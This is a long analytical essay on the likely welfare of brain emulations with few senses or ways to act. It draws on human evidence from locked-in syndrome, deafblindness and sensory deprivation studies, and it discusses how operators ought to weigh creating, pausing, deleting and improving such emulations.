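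The men in Colorado also had more stimulation and contact than the phrase "solitary confinement" suggests. Each cell had a window to the outside. After at least a week of good behaviour, the men could have a television with 20 channels, and they also got puzzles and art materials. They had books, phone calls and visits through a screen. Many had learned sign language to talk to one another through the windows in their cell doors, and others shouted.

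The study is some evidence that people can go a year with very little physical company without getting measurably worse, if they have things to watch and read and some way to communicate. It is not evidence about a lack of stimulation or a complete lack of company. Most of the isolated men had spent a stricter period, typically about three months, in punishment cells without television while they waited for a place. Their scores improved during that period too, but so did those of the men who were not isolated, perhaps because everyone was calming down after the trouble that had led to the hearing.

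O'Keefe and colleagues also describe older experiments in which prisoners volunteered for up to ten days of isolation and showed few ill effects. The McGill students struggled sooner, which suggests that the lack of varied sensation harmed them more than the lack of company. The comparison is loose, though, because prisoners are more used to confinement than students.

### What makes restriction tolerable?

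These cases differ in several ways at once, as a comparison with classic LIS shows.

| | Duration | Chosen | Can the person end it? | Company | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic LIS | Years | No | Only by refusing treatment | Carers, often family | Sight, hearing, usually touch |
| Deafblindness | Years or a lifetime | No | No | Varies | Touch, smell, taste, often some sight or hearing |
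| McGill cubicle | Up to six days | Yes, for pay | Yes | Very little | Blurred light, steady noise, dulled touch |
| Flotation | About an hour | Yes | Yes | None | Mainly sensations from inside the body |
| Colorado segregation | About two years on average | No | Only by months of good behaviour | Little, mostly at a distance | All the senses, in a monotonous place |

Duration alone does not separate the tolerable cases from the harmful ones, and neither do choice and control. Many people live well for decades with LIS, which they did not choose and cannot escape, while some of the McGill students could not stand a few days in a cubicle even though they had volunteered and could leave. Choice and control probably still matter, because being trapped is frightening in itself, and someone in a flotation tank who could not get out would soon stop relaxing.

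How well people cope with losing their senses probably depends most on whether they still receive something varied and meaningful. People can do without it for an hour or so, and may enjoy the rest. Over days or years, the people who coped best had at least one channel that brought them news, conversation or a story. Variety seems to matter more than the amount of stimulation, because the McGill students had light and sound the whole time, but neither ever changed. The effect of variety and meaning is hard to separate from that of company, since most people get both mainly from other people. Having a channel also doesn't guarantee a good life, as the depression among older people with dual sensory loss suggests.

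This inference is weak because, with only five cases that differ in at least five ways, some feature is likely to fit the pattern by chance. The studies also measured different things, from hallucinations to life satisfaction, in very different people. Expectation alone might explain much of the difference between the McGill and flotation results, because the students had reason to expect something strange and the floaters expected to relax. A fairer test would compare people within one condition, such as deafblind people with and without a shared touch-based language, while allowing for their other disabilities.

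No one is known to have lost all sensory input for years and later reported what it was like. Deafblind people keep touch, people in the complete locked-in state can usually still hear, and the McGill volunteers went home within a week. Such a report would also be very hard to obtain, because a person without any senses could not be asked anything until they had recovered. They would then be describing the condition from memory, and the former colostomy patients' low ratings of their earlier lives are a reason for caution about such testimony.

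## How closely would a limited emulation resemble these human cases?

A limited emulation could have less contact with the world than anyone in the human studies, because its builders would have to supply every sense and every means of action. Writers on emulation have discussed this since at least 2008, though often with more attention to whether the software would work than to how the emulation would feel.

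### What the emulation literature says about bodies

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), divides an emulation system into models of the brain, the body and the surroundings. They think an early emulation could do without some of the original senses and a natural-feeling body. But they consider a body and communication important for a human mind that runs for a long time. They cite a 1966 study by Zubek and MacNeill as evidence that losing sensation or movement impairs thinking and perception within a few days.

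Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish adequate simulations of a body or environment, which give the emulation enough information to function, from convincing ones, which feel much like the real thing. They think a video-game engine or an online world such as Second Life might be adequate for testing, even with only sight and sound. A person might adapt to such a world, they write, but would probably find it confining or short of stimulation. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's ideas also suggests that worlds like Second Life could be too boring.

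Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing world would take several hundred trillion calculations a second, a tiny fraction of what the brain model would need. So if an emulation spent years in a bare world, it would probably be because nobody had done the work of building a better one.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap uses evidence from disability when it discusses the spinal cord. A scan of the brain alone would miss the movement skills stored in the cord. A generic simulated cord might learn to work with the brain, but this could take months of the emulation's own time, during which its body would be "essentially paralysed". Sandberg and Bostrom think this might not threaten the emulation's identity, since people with spinal injuries remain the same people, but they worry that it would make the emulation less useful. They do not consider there how the months of paralysis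 would feel, although studies of spinal injury provide more evidence about that than about identity. Builders could avoid the problem by also scanning the cord, which has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

Sandberg's 2014 ethics paper directly addresses welfare. Its publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), includes the question of how to guarantee emulations a good quality of life. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warned that flawed early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". Brain damage is a better comparison for a faulty copy than LIS, which leaves most of a person's intellect intact.

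*Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) argues that even an emulated person would need some kind of body. Much of the brain deals with sensing and moving, and those areas are closely connected to the ones used for thinking. The paper adds that people build abstract ideas on bodily experience, as when they say that prices are "going up".

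Linssen and Lemmens do not test this claim against people who have lost the use of their bodies. The Spanish accountant wrote two books with LIS, so an adult can evidently think well with hardly any movement. But he still has a body that sends signals to his brain, and he formed his ideas while he could walk. His case does not show whether a mind could manage with no body at all, or could develop without one.

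Chomanski compares emulations with small children, because both depend on other people for everything. He borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski thinks it would be bad for an adult to remain that vulnerable indefinitely, other things being equal.

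People with LIS are a closer comparison than children, since they have adult minds and depend on others for food, washing and sometimes breathing. Most of those in Bruno's survey rated their lives positively after years of dependence, so such dependence is compatible with a good life. But they usually had more than one possible carer, and the law restricts what carers may do. On Chomanski's account, both make a person less vulnerable. An emulation in a private laboratory might have neither protection.

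### The state of emulation research

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as of autumn 2025. Researchers had mapped all the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, and whole-brain models based on such maps had correctly predicted how some feeding and grooming circuits respond. Models of a tiny worm with about 300 neurons could control a simulated body and reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviour. But nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail was about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Some simulations had approached the size of a human brain, but only as feasibility tests with greatly simplified biology. A companion summary, *State of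 Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

### A comparison with LIS

The table compares a limited emulation of an adult with a person who has classic LIS after a stroke.

| Feature | Person with classic LIS | Limited emulation |
|---|---|---|
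| Senses | Sight, hearing and usually touch | Whatever the builders connect, possibly nothing |
| Action | Blinking and vertical eye movement, sometimes more later | Anything from nothing to a whole simulated body |
| Communication | Slow, but possible with a patient helper | Anything from nothing to fast text |
| Signals from the body | Present, including pain and hunger | Missing, fixed or simulated |
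| Company and care | Carers every day, often family | Operators, and perhaps nobody the original person knew |
| Cognition | Mostly intact, with some difficulties | Dependent on the quality of the scan and model |
| Suddenness | Sudden | Sudden, though the person may have agreed to it |
| Prospect of improvement | Some recovery, usually limited | Large and quick if the operators choose, otherwise none |

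An emulation would not necessarily be worse off than someone with LIS in any of these respects. It might type faster than a person with LIS can communicate by blinking, and it might never be in pain. The human evidence covers one fairly narrow combination of these features, but emulations could have almost any.

A person with LIS still gets signals from inside the body, such as hunger, which stops when a carer feeds them. An emulation's builders would have to decide what to send its brain in place of these signals. They could leave out most causes of pain, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that simulating the pain of inflammation may be needlessly realistic. Omitting them would be an advantage over LIS, since about half the people Bonin and colleagues surveyed had recently been in pain.

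Careless settings could cause an emulation lasting discomfort. The brain detects thirst partly from how salty the blood is, so a model that held this value slightly too high could leave an emulation permanently thirsty. Breathlessness arises partly when the brain commands a breath and the lungs do not send back the expected signals. An emulation whose brainstem kept trying to breathe without simulated lungs might feel that it was suffocating. Nobody knows whether this would happen. If it did, the evidence on adaptation to paralysis would offer little reassurance, because thirst and breathlessness continually draw attention, unlike a motionless arm.

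An emulation's ability to enjoy the company of living people would depend on its speed as well as their goodwill. If it ran a hundred times faster than a living brain, a visitor's ten-second pause would feel to it like nearly 17 minutes. If it ran a hundred times slower, a minute of the visitor's speech would seem to pass in 0.6 seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that early emulations would probably run at close to normal speed, which would avoid both problems.

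Cognition is harder to predict. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that neuron-tracing software can miss some of the connections between neurons. If those connections store memories, the errors could erase or distort the memories. An emulation might then have a good voice link to its family but not remember who they are.

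The change would usually feel abrupt, like a stroke and unlike the gradual course of ALS. Sandberg and Bostrom expect scanning to lose the brain's current activity, and with it memories of the time just before the scan. An emulation might remember driving to the clinic and then find that it had no legs. Unlike someone who has had a stroke, it might also remember agreeing to the change. In the Polish study of ALS, people who had received a ventilator in an emergency were no less happy later than those who had planned it. This is slightly reassuring, but the study began long after the first days.

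The prospect of improvement could help or harm an emulation. Operators might connect a camera overnight, a bigger improvement than most people with LIS can expect. But an emulation that expected a camera any day might put off getting used to life without one, as patients with temporary colostomies may have done. If the camera never came, the emulation could remain unable to see without having adapted to that.

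### Why an emulation might never adapt

Much of the human evidence depends on the brain's ability to change. Someone who adapts to LIS learns a new way to communicate, comes to want different things, and recovers from the misery of the first months. An emulation could reproduce the brain as it was on the day of the scan and still be unable to make some of these changes.

The brain changes at several speeds. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, repeated activity can briefly strengthen or weaken the connections between neurons, and more lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours. The tiny spines that carry many of these connections can appear or disappear within hours to days. Neurons' branches grow and retract over months. The brain also grows some new neurons, which takes more than a week.

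A team that wanted only a short demonstration could sensibly leave out the brain's slowest processes. Sandberg and Bostrom say that modellers could probably ignore new neurons if the emulation had to run faithfully for only a few days and did not need long-term memory or adaptation (the brain's adjustment in general, not happiness in particular). They think the growth and loss of neurons' branches and spines probably matters for learning and adaptation. Leaving these processes out becomes dangerous if the demonstration works and the team keeps the emulation running for years.

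Users would soon notice if an emulation could not learn at all, because it would forget each conversation, but they might not notice if it learned quickly but lacked the slower changes involved in adaptation. Such an emulation could remember yesterday's visitors, tell jokes and do well on memory tests, yet miss its body as badly in the third year as in the first week.

Early testing would not reveal this fault. Linssen and Koene recommend a broad set of tests of memory, language, planning and social skills. They also see a case for starting immediately after the upload, because an emulated person's needs and goals would probably shift later and make comparison with the original harder. But people adapt partly by changing their needs and goals, so testers who wanted to know whether an emulation could adapt would have to keep questioning it for months.

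In the simple model of adaptation given earlier, an emulation with this fault never recovers any of its initial loss, whereas both people in the worked example had recovered part of theirs within twelve years.

Even an emulation fully able to adapt might not have time to do so. Operators could restore it from the same saved copy every morning, so that it was always living through its first day without a body. Or they could run it slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, it would experience less than four days during a year-long project. People with LIS who rate their lives as good have typically had years to adapt.

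Mood depends on chemical signals as well as the connections between neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom count about ten major neurotransmitters, which carry signals between neurons, and more than 200 neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond. Neuromodulators affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception, so Sandberg and Bostrom think modelling all their interactions is probably crucial. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current brain models still largely leave them out. Hormones pose a similar problem because many come from outside the brain. The adrenal glands, for example, release the stress hormone cortisol, which acts on the brain to help end the stress response. An emulation without this feedback might stay frightened long after a person would have calmed down.

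Linssen and Koene warn that cheaper, less detailed emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including ones that do not occur in nature. The closest human evidence is discouraging, since the people with mental disabilities in Ta's study showed no clear recovery. The comparison is loose, however, because those people had living brains with mostly ordinary chemistry.

Errors in the emulated chemistry could also blunt all feeling. An emulation without a working reward system might feel no distress about its missing body and no pleasure in anything else. It could truthfully say that it didn't mind being unable to move. Someone familiar with the disability paradox might mistake this for successful adaptation, but the emulation would be more like people with akinetic mutism, who form hardly any intentions, than like contented people with LIS.

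Asking an emulation about other things could help to distinguish adaptation from a fault in its emotions. People who have adapted to a restriction still like some things and dislike others. The man who spelled out messages with a brain implant, for example, wanted loud music, beer, socks and a barbecue. An emulation that was equally indifferent to its body, its children and its favourite band would probably have an emotional fault.

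Nobody knows which biological processes hedonic adaptation needs. If people adapt mainly by turning their attention to other things, fairly ordinary learning might be enough, but if they have to revise their idea of a good life over several years, slower biological changes may be essential. The argument that an emulation would share the psychology behind the LIS reports therefore depends on details that early builders would have practical reasons to leave out.

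### Text in and text out

Suppose a laboratory emulates Daniel, a 50-year-old piano teacher who agreed to the scan, and the emulation is good enough to learn and regulate its mood. In the simplest useful version, people type to it and it types back.

No group of people lives quite as a limited emulation would. LIS is the nearest match for its narrow output, and deafblindness for its narrow input. But even Helen Keller, who was deafblind, could walk, eat and feel the sun. Someone who was deafblind and also had LIS would be a closer comparison, but none of the surveys describes such a person.

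The emulation would have to be able to perceive the words. Sandberg and Bostrom note that sights or sounds would be relatively easy to add through the simulated body, so Daniel's emulation might read print in an otherwise empty field of view, or hear a voice in silence. It could reply by trying to speak, and software could turn the attempt into text. The man who used a brain implant at home communicated quickly this way, so communication might be much easier for the emulation than for most people with LIS.

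The human evidence gives some reason for hope. Speech was one of the few things linked to happiness in Bruno's survey, and people in monotonous conditions seem to cope better when they still receive varied, meaningful stimulation. A text channel could provide conversation, news and novels. But the emulation could not touch anything, and it would receive no input when nobody was typing. If its operators were away from six in the evening until nine the next morning, it might face 15 hours of near-total sensory deprivation.

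Operators could pause an emulation when one conversation ended and restart it when the next began. It does not need to keep running to survive, and it would not experience the gap. No carer can do this for a person with LIS. Pausing would make a text-only life less lonely, but it would also give operators complete control over when the emulation is awake.

### Rich input with no output

Now suppose Daniel's emulation can see, hear and feel a detailed world but cannot affect it. The closest human cases are people in the complete locked-in state and people with CMD whom nobody has yet recognised as conscious. These cases show that a mind can remain active in such conditions, but they provide very little evidence about how good or bad those lives are, because researchers can't ask a person about their life until they find a way for that person to answer.

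Even the emulation's sensory experience would be odd. People's view changes when they move their eyes, but if the emulation tried to look at a face, the camera would stay still. Linssen and Lemmens cite research in which delays and mismatches between the senses ruin a person's feeling of being present in an artificial body. With no control at all, the emulation might experience the world more like an endless film.

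A paralysed person's muscles may be beyond repair, but an emulation's motor signals would still exist as numbers in a computer. The man in the complete locked-in state needed brain surgery before he could answer, whereas operators could read any of an emulation's cells without surgery. They might not understand the signals at first because, as Linssen and Koene acknowledge, nobody can yet generally decode what neurons' firing means. But they could let the emulation learn to control a tone, as the man did.

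Operators could therefore probably end an emulation's lack of output if they thought to check for it. Until then, the emulation could not tell anyone that it was thirsty. Two ideas about how to detect or end an emulation's suffering assume that it can communicate. Sandberg told Live Science that the way to find out whether software can suffer may be to build a human emulation and ask whether it is in pain. Linssen and Koene imagine that a suffering emulation could ask its operator to shut it down.

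### Neither input nor output

We have the least human evidence about the early test that seems simplest to build, a brain model connected to nothing. LIS cannot serve as a guide, because the survey respondents had hearing, sight and company. Flotation is not a much better guide, because floaters choose a short session and can still feel their bodies.

Dreaming is another partial comparison. During the most vivid dreams, a sleeper's muscles are largely paralysed and few outside signals get through, yet the sleeper can have rich and sometimes pleasant experiences. So a brain without outside input need not experience misery, or even emptiness. But dreams depend on a particular chemical state of the brain. Most dreamers also do not realise they are cut off from the world, whereas an emulation of Daniel's waking brain might realise it at once.

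In a run of a few minutes, the emulation's reaction might depend mostly on what it remembered. If it recalled agreeing to a short test, it might wait calmly, but without that memory it might think it had died. Over weeks, it could not adapt in the usual ways, because it would have nothing new to pay attention to, no skill to practise and no goal it could achieve except in thought. It might hallucinate, as some of the McGill volunteers did, or become too disorganised to have a point of view. An observer's horror would be a poor guide to which of these happened, but no evidence from disabled people shows that the horror is misplaced.

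### A crude but usable body

Suppose instead that Daniel's emulation has a clumsy robot body or a simple simulated one. It can see, hear, speak and move, but it has little sense of touch and its hands are too slow for the piano. This case resembles incomplete LIS, or tetraplegia with a powered wheelchair, and the human evidence applies to it better than to the other copies of Daniel. Many people with injuries high in the spinal cord are glad to be alive, and the panel studies suggest that people often recover some but not all of the satisfaction they lose when they become disabled.

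Linssen and Lemmens say that the brain adapts quickly to new kinds of embodiment. People who see through a robot's camera and control where it looks soon feel present where the robot is, and their skin reacts to a threat against the robot as it would to a threat against themselves. But Linssen and Lemmens also predict that someone with primitive tools, or tools that take great skill to use, may experience "a type of claustrophobia".

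Both could be true, because feeling that a body is one's own is different from being content with it. The robot experiments show that people quickly come to feel present in a robot, but a person could feel fully present in a body they hated. The prediction of claustrophobia may suffer from the usual errors of affective forecasting. People can imagine the frustration of the first day with slow hands more easily than the thousandth day, when Daniel's emulation might be teaching harmony to a class. Linssen and Lemmens expect the limits of an artificial body to stay noticeable because people would run into them every day, but many wheelchair users, who encounter stairs every day, say that their lives are good.

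The early months could still be hard. If the builders had used a generic spinal cord, the emulation might have to learn to control its body starting from almost complete paralysis. Rehabilitation after a spinal injury is a reasonable guide to this, except that an engineer might be able to improve the controls while the emulation practised.

### A mind that develops in a limited world

An emulation could develop from scratch instead of being copied from an adult. Linssen and Lemmens mention software that would model the growth of a human nervous system from one or a few cells. The resulting mind might grow up with text, simple sounds and a body that can do little more than point.

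Daniel's emulation would remember playing the piano, and much of its idea of a good day would come from a life with hands. It would be like someone who becomes disabled at 50. Mira would have formed her idea of a good day in the world she has. She may be more like people born with a disability, who were more satisfied in Bogart's survey than people who had acquired one. Pitying the two minds for having no hands might therefore be partly right for Daniel's emulation but mostly wrong for Mira.

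The comparison between Mira and people disabled from birth has limits. The people Bogart surveyed had mobility disabilities, and most presumably grew up with sight, hearing, touch and a family. People who are deafblind from birth may be closer to her, but researchers have rarely studied them, and no child is known to have grown up with as little as she would have.

A very restricted upbringing might also prevent some abilities from developing. Children who cannot see clearly in their early years may never develop normal vision, even if surgeons later repair their eyes. The argument that people build abstract ideas on bodily experience is more worrying for Mira than for Daniel's emulation, which would have 50 years of such experience to draw on. If it is right, a mind that had never moved or touched anything might not understand much of the text people sent it. Mira might then be content but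 lack many of the thoughts and relationships that people with LIS still enjoy.

Mira would be less likely than a copied adult to have the fault that prevents adaptation, because a model that could not change could not grow up. She would therefore be more likely to be able to adjust to new circumstances, though her moods might still not work normally. Better hands would restore something Daniel's emulation had lost, whereas Mira would have to learn what hands were for, and she might reasonably want to decide for herself whether to have them.

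## How should the welfare of an emulation with few senses or means of action be judged?

Anyone responsible for an emulation like Daniel's text-only copy would have to judge how its life was going and act on that judgment. They could mistakenly project their own horror onto the emulation, as the emergency staff did when they imagined living with a spinal injury. They could also make the opposite mistake of assuming that it will adapt, and use this as an excuse for leaving it in poor conditions.

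The harm each mistake does depends on the decision, such as whether to create a limited emulation, keep one running, or improve the conditions of an existing one.

### Creating, continuing and improving

Suppose a laboratory has Daniel's scan but has not run it. If people wrongly stop the project out of horror, a life that would have been good never begins. Philosophers disagree about whether this harms anyone. It could be a loss to Daniel if he was dying and hoped to survive as an emulation. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think such survival is possible.

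If the laboratory wrongly counts on adaptation, it creates someone who suffers. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that creators can wrong an emulation by making it when they can foresee harming it, mainly for other people's benefit. According to Chomanski, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger goes further and would ban all research on artificial consciousness, partly because researchers might cause suffering without being able to detect it.

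Saying that the emulation will adapt is a weak defence of creating such a life. Even if it eventually adapted almost completely, it would first have to live through a period of adjustment that could last years.

Once the emulation is running, horror at its condition becomes more dangerous, because acting on it could mean deleting someone whose life is good or soon will be. The evidence on adaptation is most useful at this stage, because the decision depends on whether the rest of the emulation's life will be worth having. If the emulation can adapt, its misery in the first week is a poor guide to that. People with LIS were in a similar position when they rated their lives, since the stroke had already happened and nobody could give them their old lives back. But an operator who is too confident about adaptation could keep someone running in misery for years.

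Adaptation hardly matters when operators are deciding whether to connect a camera. Operators who are horrified by the emulation's condition may waste some money and effort on senses it could have managed without, but that is a smaller mistake than trusting it to adapt and connecting nothing, which may needlessly leave it for decades without seeing a face. Studies of adaptation show how well people do without something, but those people might still do better with it. Operators would also have an unusually strong duty to help, because they would control almost everything in the emulation's world. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who think that the manager of a simulated world would have "the obligations of a god".

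### Assuming the same mental properties

Operators would have to make these decisions without knowing whether the emulation felt anything. Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for treating virtual animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his advice to assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. Under this principle, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is cruel if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel. Sandberg told Live Science that people should likewise treat emulated humans well, even if they doubt that the emulations feel.

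Daniel would probably dread living by text alone. An emulation with his mental properties would share that dread, but also his tendency to overestimate how long bad feelings last and his ability to get used to things. Sandberg's principle is therefore a reason to expect the emulation to be frightened on its first day, but not to infer from that fear how it will feel in its tenth year.

Applying the principle cautiously requires different assumptions before and after an emulation is created. Beforehand, a careful laboratory would assume that the emulation could suffer as much as Daniel and would want evidence that it could adapt, because early builders might leave out the slow brain changes that adaptation needs. Once the emulation was running, the same assumptions would be dangerous, because someone who suffers and cannot adapt may seem better off deleted. The cautious approach would then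 be to take seriously the possibility that the emulation will adapt.

The principle could also oblige laboratories to keep badly made emulations running. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, Sandberg reasons that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a person in some condition, it would be wrong to do it to an emulation in the same condition. He worries that laboratories could end up with many emulation "patients" who used a lot of resources and had no realistic hope of a cure. But the same reasoning would give emulations patients' rights. Bruno and colleagues consider people with LIS competent to decide whether to continue treatment, so an emulation whose mind worked well should be able to ask its operators to stop running it.

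### Pausing instead of deleting

Graham's burden-of-proof argument supports keeping conscious patients alive when their welfare is uncertain. But Kahane and Savulescu, in *Brain damage and the moral significance of consciousness*, question the common assumption that evidence of consciousness gives a strong reason to preserve life.

The burden-of-proof argument has a different weakness when applied to emulations, because it relies heavily on death being permanent. Sandberg told Live Science that in death, experience and identity always stop irreversibly, whereas emulations could have "partial deaths", such as losing their memories since the last backup. Operators could also stop Daniel's emulation, save its exact state and restart it years later. Bostrom and Shulman compare surviving as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and the comparison applies equally well to being restarted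 after a pause.

Pausing the emulation could avoid both mistakes. If it is in agony, the agony stops, and if it would have adapted, it still can after it restarts. Graham writes that doctors and families often let patients die early because they fear that a patient will become "trapped", with no way of ending their life once their body is stable. Operators would not face this pressure to decide quickly, because they could stop an emulation on any later day. Pausing might also save money, since Graham puts the cost of caring for a patient with CMD at about £90,000 a year, and storing a file would presumably cost far less.

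Pausing also has drawbacks. An emulation cannot adapt while it is paused, and its family and friends grow older without it. It might also object to being stopped. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists proposed rights for humanlike emulations, the first of which is not to be shut down against one's will. If the laboratory went bankrupt or lost interest, it might never restart the emulation, and the pause would in effect be a deletion. The option to pause might also make people careless about creating emulations, because they could use it as an excuse, much as they could use the claim that an emulation will adapt.

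### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows when pausing makes sense. Suppose Daniel's text-only emulation has just started running and is very unhappy. A good year of its life counts as +1, a miserable year as −1, and a year of not running as 0. The operators are considering the next ten years of its own time. If it can adapt, it will have one miserable year and nine good ones, for a total of +8. If it cannot, it will have ten miserable years, for a total of −10. Let p be the probability that it can adapt.

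- **Continue.** If the operators run it for all ten years, the expected value is 8p − 10(1 − p).
- **Pause.** The operators save its state and investigate whether it can adapt, perhaps by checking which brain processes the model includes. They have a 50% chance of finding out. If they find that it can adapt, there is a 90% chance that somebody restarts it. Otherwise it stays in storage. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 × 8p, or 3.6p.
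- **Delete.** The value is 0.

| Probability that it can adapt | Continue for ten years | Pause | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0 |

Pausing is better than continuing unless the chance of adaptation is above about 69%. It is never worse than deleting, because operators can delete a saved emulation later but cannot bring back a deleted one. It is no better than deleting, however, if nobody learns anything during the pause or nobody restarts the emulation. (Counting deletion as a wrong in itself, as Bradley and Saad generally would, makes it look worse still.)

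These results depend heavily on the assumption that operators who continue the emulation must do so for all ten years. Suppose they can tell after one year whether it has adapted, and stop it if it has not. A failure to adapt then subtracts 1 point instead of 10, so continuing is worth 8p − (1 − p). At a 60% chance of adaptation, that is 4.4, about twice the value of pausing. A trial year is better than a pause if the chance of adaptation is above about 19%.

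A trial year makes sense only if the misery is fairly mild. For an emulation that felt it was suffocating, a bad year might count as −10, and nine good years could not make up for it. In that case, the operators should stop the emulation at once and look for the fault. In less extreme cases, the best option depends mainly on whether the operators can find out how the emulation is doing and are willing to act on what they learn.

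### Rules suggested by the human evidence

The studies were all of humans, so any rules for emulations based on them are inferences. The first is that operators should open a reliable channel of communication before doing anything else. They should test the channel, to avoid repeating the mistake of the retracted Tübingen study, and could begin with questions whose answers they can check, such as the name of Daniel's street. The emulation should also be able to raise subjects itself, so that it can report problems the operators have not thought to ask about.

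Operators should then keep asking, because people can change their minds, as some people with LIS did about resuscitation. It makes sense to ask the emulation both how it feels now and how its life is going, because the answers may differ. But repeated questions are useless if operators restore the emulation from the same file before each one.

An emulation might ask for deletion in its first few weeks. Bruno and colleagues discuss the human equivalent. They write that a request for assisted death is legally valid mainly when suffering is unbearable and the situation is irreversible. They argue that nobody can know whether a newly locked-in person's unhappiness is irreversible until the person's well-being has settled after rehabilitation, which may take up to a year. They would respond to early requests to die with sympathy but propose a moratorium. They also cite an earlier study of seven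 long-term survivors of locked-in syndrome. Four reported suicidal thoughts, but all seven wanted life-sustaining treatment.

An emulation's settling period should be measured in subjective time, which Bostrom and Shulman hold is proportional to the speed of computation. A subjective year takes 36.5 days at ten times human speed and ten years at a tenth of human speed. Time spent paused does not count. A fast emulation might therefore finish its year before its family had visited more than a few times, and that year would be a poor test of what its life could be like. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has raised the related question of whether emulations should have a right to run in real time so that they can interact properly with everyone else.

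One year may also be too short to distinguish slow adaptation from a lasting loss. But it would be cruel to make an emulation in constant agony wait a year. Unlike doctors with a patient, its operators could pause it at its request while they looked for the cause.

Operators can justify a settling period only if they treat anxiety and pain during it. Bruno and colleagues think more vigorous treatment of anxiety may be valuable for people with locked-in syndrome. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave pain out of the simulation. Operators could do the same for emulated people.

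Operators should also offer an emulation more options even if it reports being content, but it should be free to decline them. Like Claire, it could be happy with its life and still benefit from more company or a faster way to communicate.

### Contentment set by the operator

All of these rules rely partly on the emulation's reports, which its operators could interfere with. If an operator chose a rating, it would be evidence only of what the operator wanted. The ratings that Bruno's respondents gave were evidence about their lives because nobody could make them happy by editing a file.

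Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma. A company builds her from thousands of people's brain scans and trains her to be safe and useful. Its engineers delete unwelcome beliefs, make her anxious or afraid when she has the wrong thoughts, and adjust her until her new values feel like her own. If asked, she would heartily say that she was happy filing taxes. Bradley and Saad think the company is plausibly exploiting her anyway, because she never freely agreed to the work and the company shaped her attitudes.

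An operator could interfere with only what the emulation says, so that Daniel's emulation typed "I'm fine" while feeling wretched and was unable to report how it felt. Or the operator could change how the emulation feels. Its contentment would then be real, and the reasons for discounting it would be less obvious.

One reason to accept such contentment is that people already accept something similar in themselves. Someone who takes an antidepressant may feel better although nothing in their circumstances has changed, and nobody tells them they only think they feel better. People also don't choose the genes that help make them cheerful. A hedonist would count the emulation's pleasant experiences whatever caused them. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI's motivations, and they list a greater capacity to enjoy life and withstand adversity among the benefits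 of being able to modify minds. It would also be cruel to leave Daniel's emulation miserable just to keep its answers informative.

One reason to discount engineered contentment is that the operator may have a financial motive to produce it. Stopping an emulation from minding that it has no hands might be much cheaper than building the hands, and the operator who saved the money would also control the evidence about the emulation's welfare. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds when somebody has engineered the consent. They would try to avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. They also point out that changing someone's motives can remove their wish to reverse the change. An objective-list theorist could add that even real contentment does not replace missing friends or music.

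Both sides are partly right. If the emulation really feels better, that should count in favour of keeping it running, at least to the extent that pleasant experience matters. But its contentment is no evidence of whether its conditions are good enough, so operators should give it almost no weight when deciding whether to improve them. A hedonist might still see nothing wrong with creating more emulations like it, while someone who thinks a good life needs more than pleasant feelings could object.

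It also matters who asked for the change. Daniel's emulation asking for something to reduce its panic, as a patient might, is different from an operator turning down its distress without asking it, until it stops complaining. One sign of acceptable treatment is that the emulation can still dislike things. If it is calmer but still complains when the text link breaks, its contentment is more likely to depend on its circumstances.

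Reflection is less of a safeguard for an emulation than for a patient. Graham describes D. W. Bruckner's proposal that we should presume in favour of adaptive preferences unless the person fails to endorse them on reflection. This is reasonable for someone who has had ten years with LIS to think about what they want, but it would not help Emma, because the engineers gave her an aversion to reflecting on her own values.

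Other people would therefore have to make sure the operator is honest. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but with a hidden device in the child's body that lets one man alter their mood, personality and intelligence, or kill them. Chomanski thinks accepting would be permissible if everyone could be relied on to act justly, but wrong if people were selfish and cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so he looks to institutions for protection and prefers several competing ones to a single central authority. For an emulation, this could mean having someone independent question it and check its records, so that the people who can edit its mood are not also the ones who report how it feels.

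### Restoring the senses and asking again

Emulations would allow a check that is impossible with patients. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a mind could observe the effects of a later modification and approve or veto it. Operators could wake a version of Daniel's emulation from before they adjusted its mood, show it what the later version had written, and ask whether it would have wanted the change. They could also undo the adjustment in the later version, give it fuller senses, let it live that way for a while, and ask what it now thought of its years with only text.

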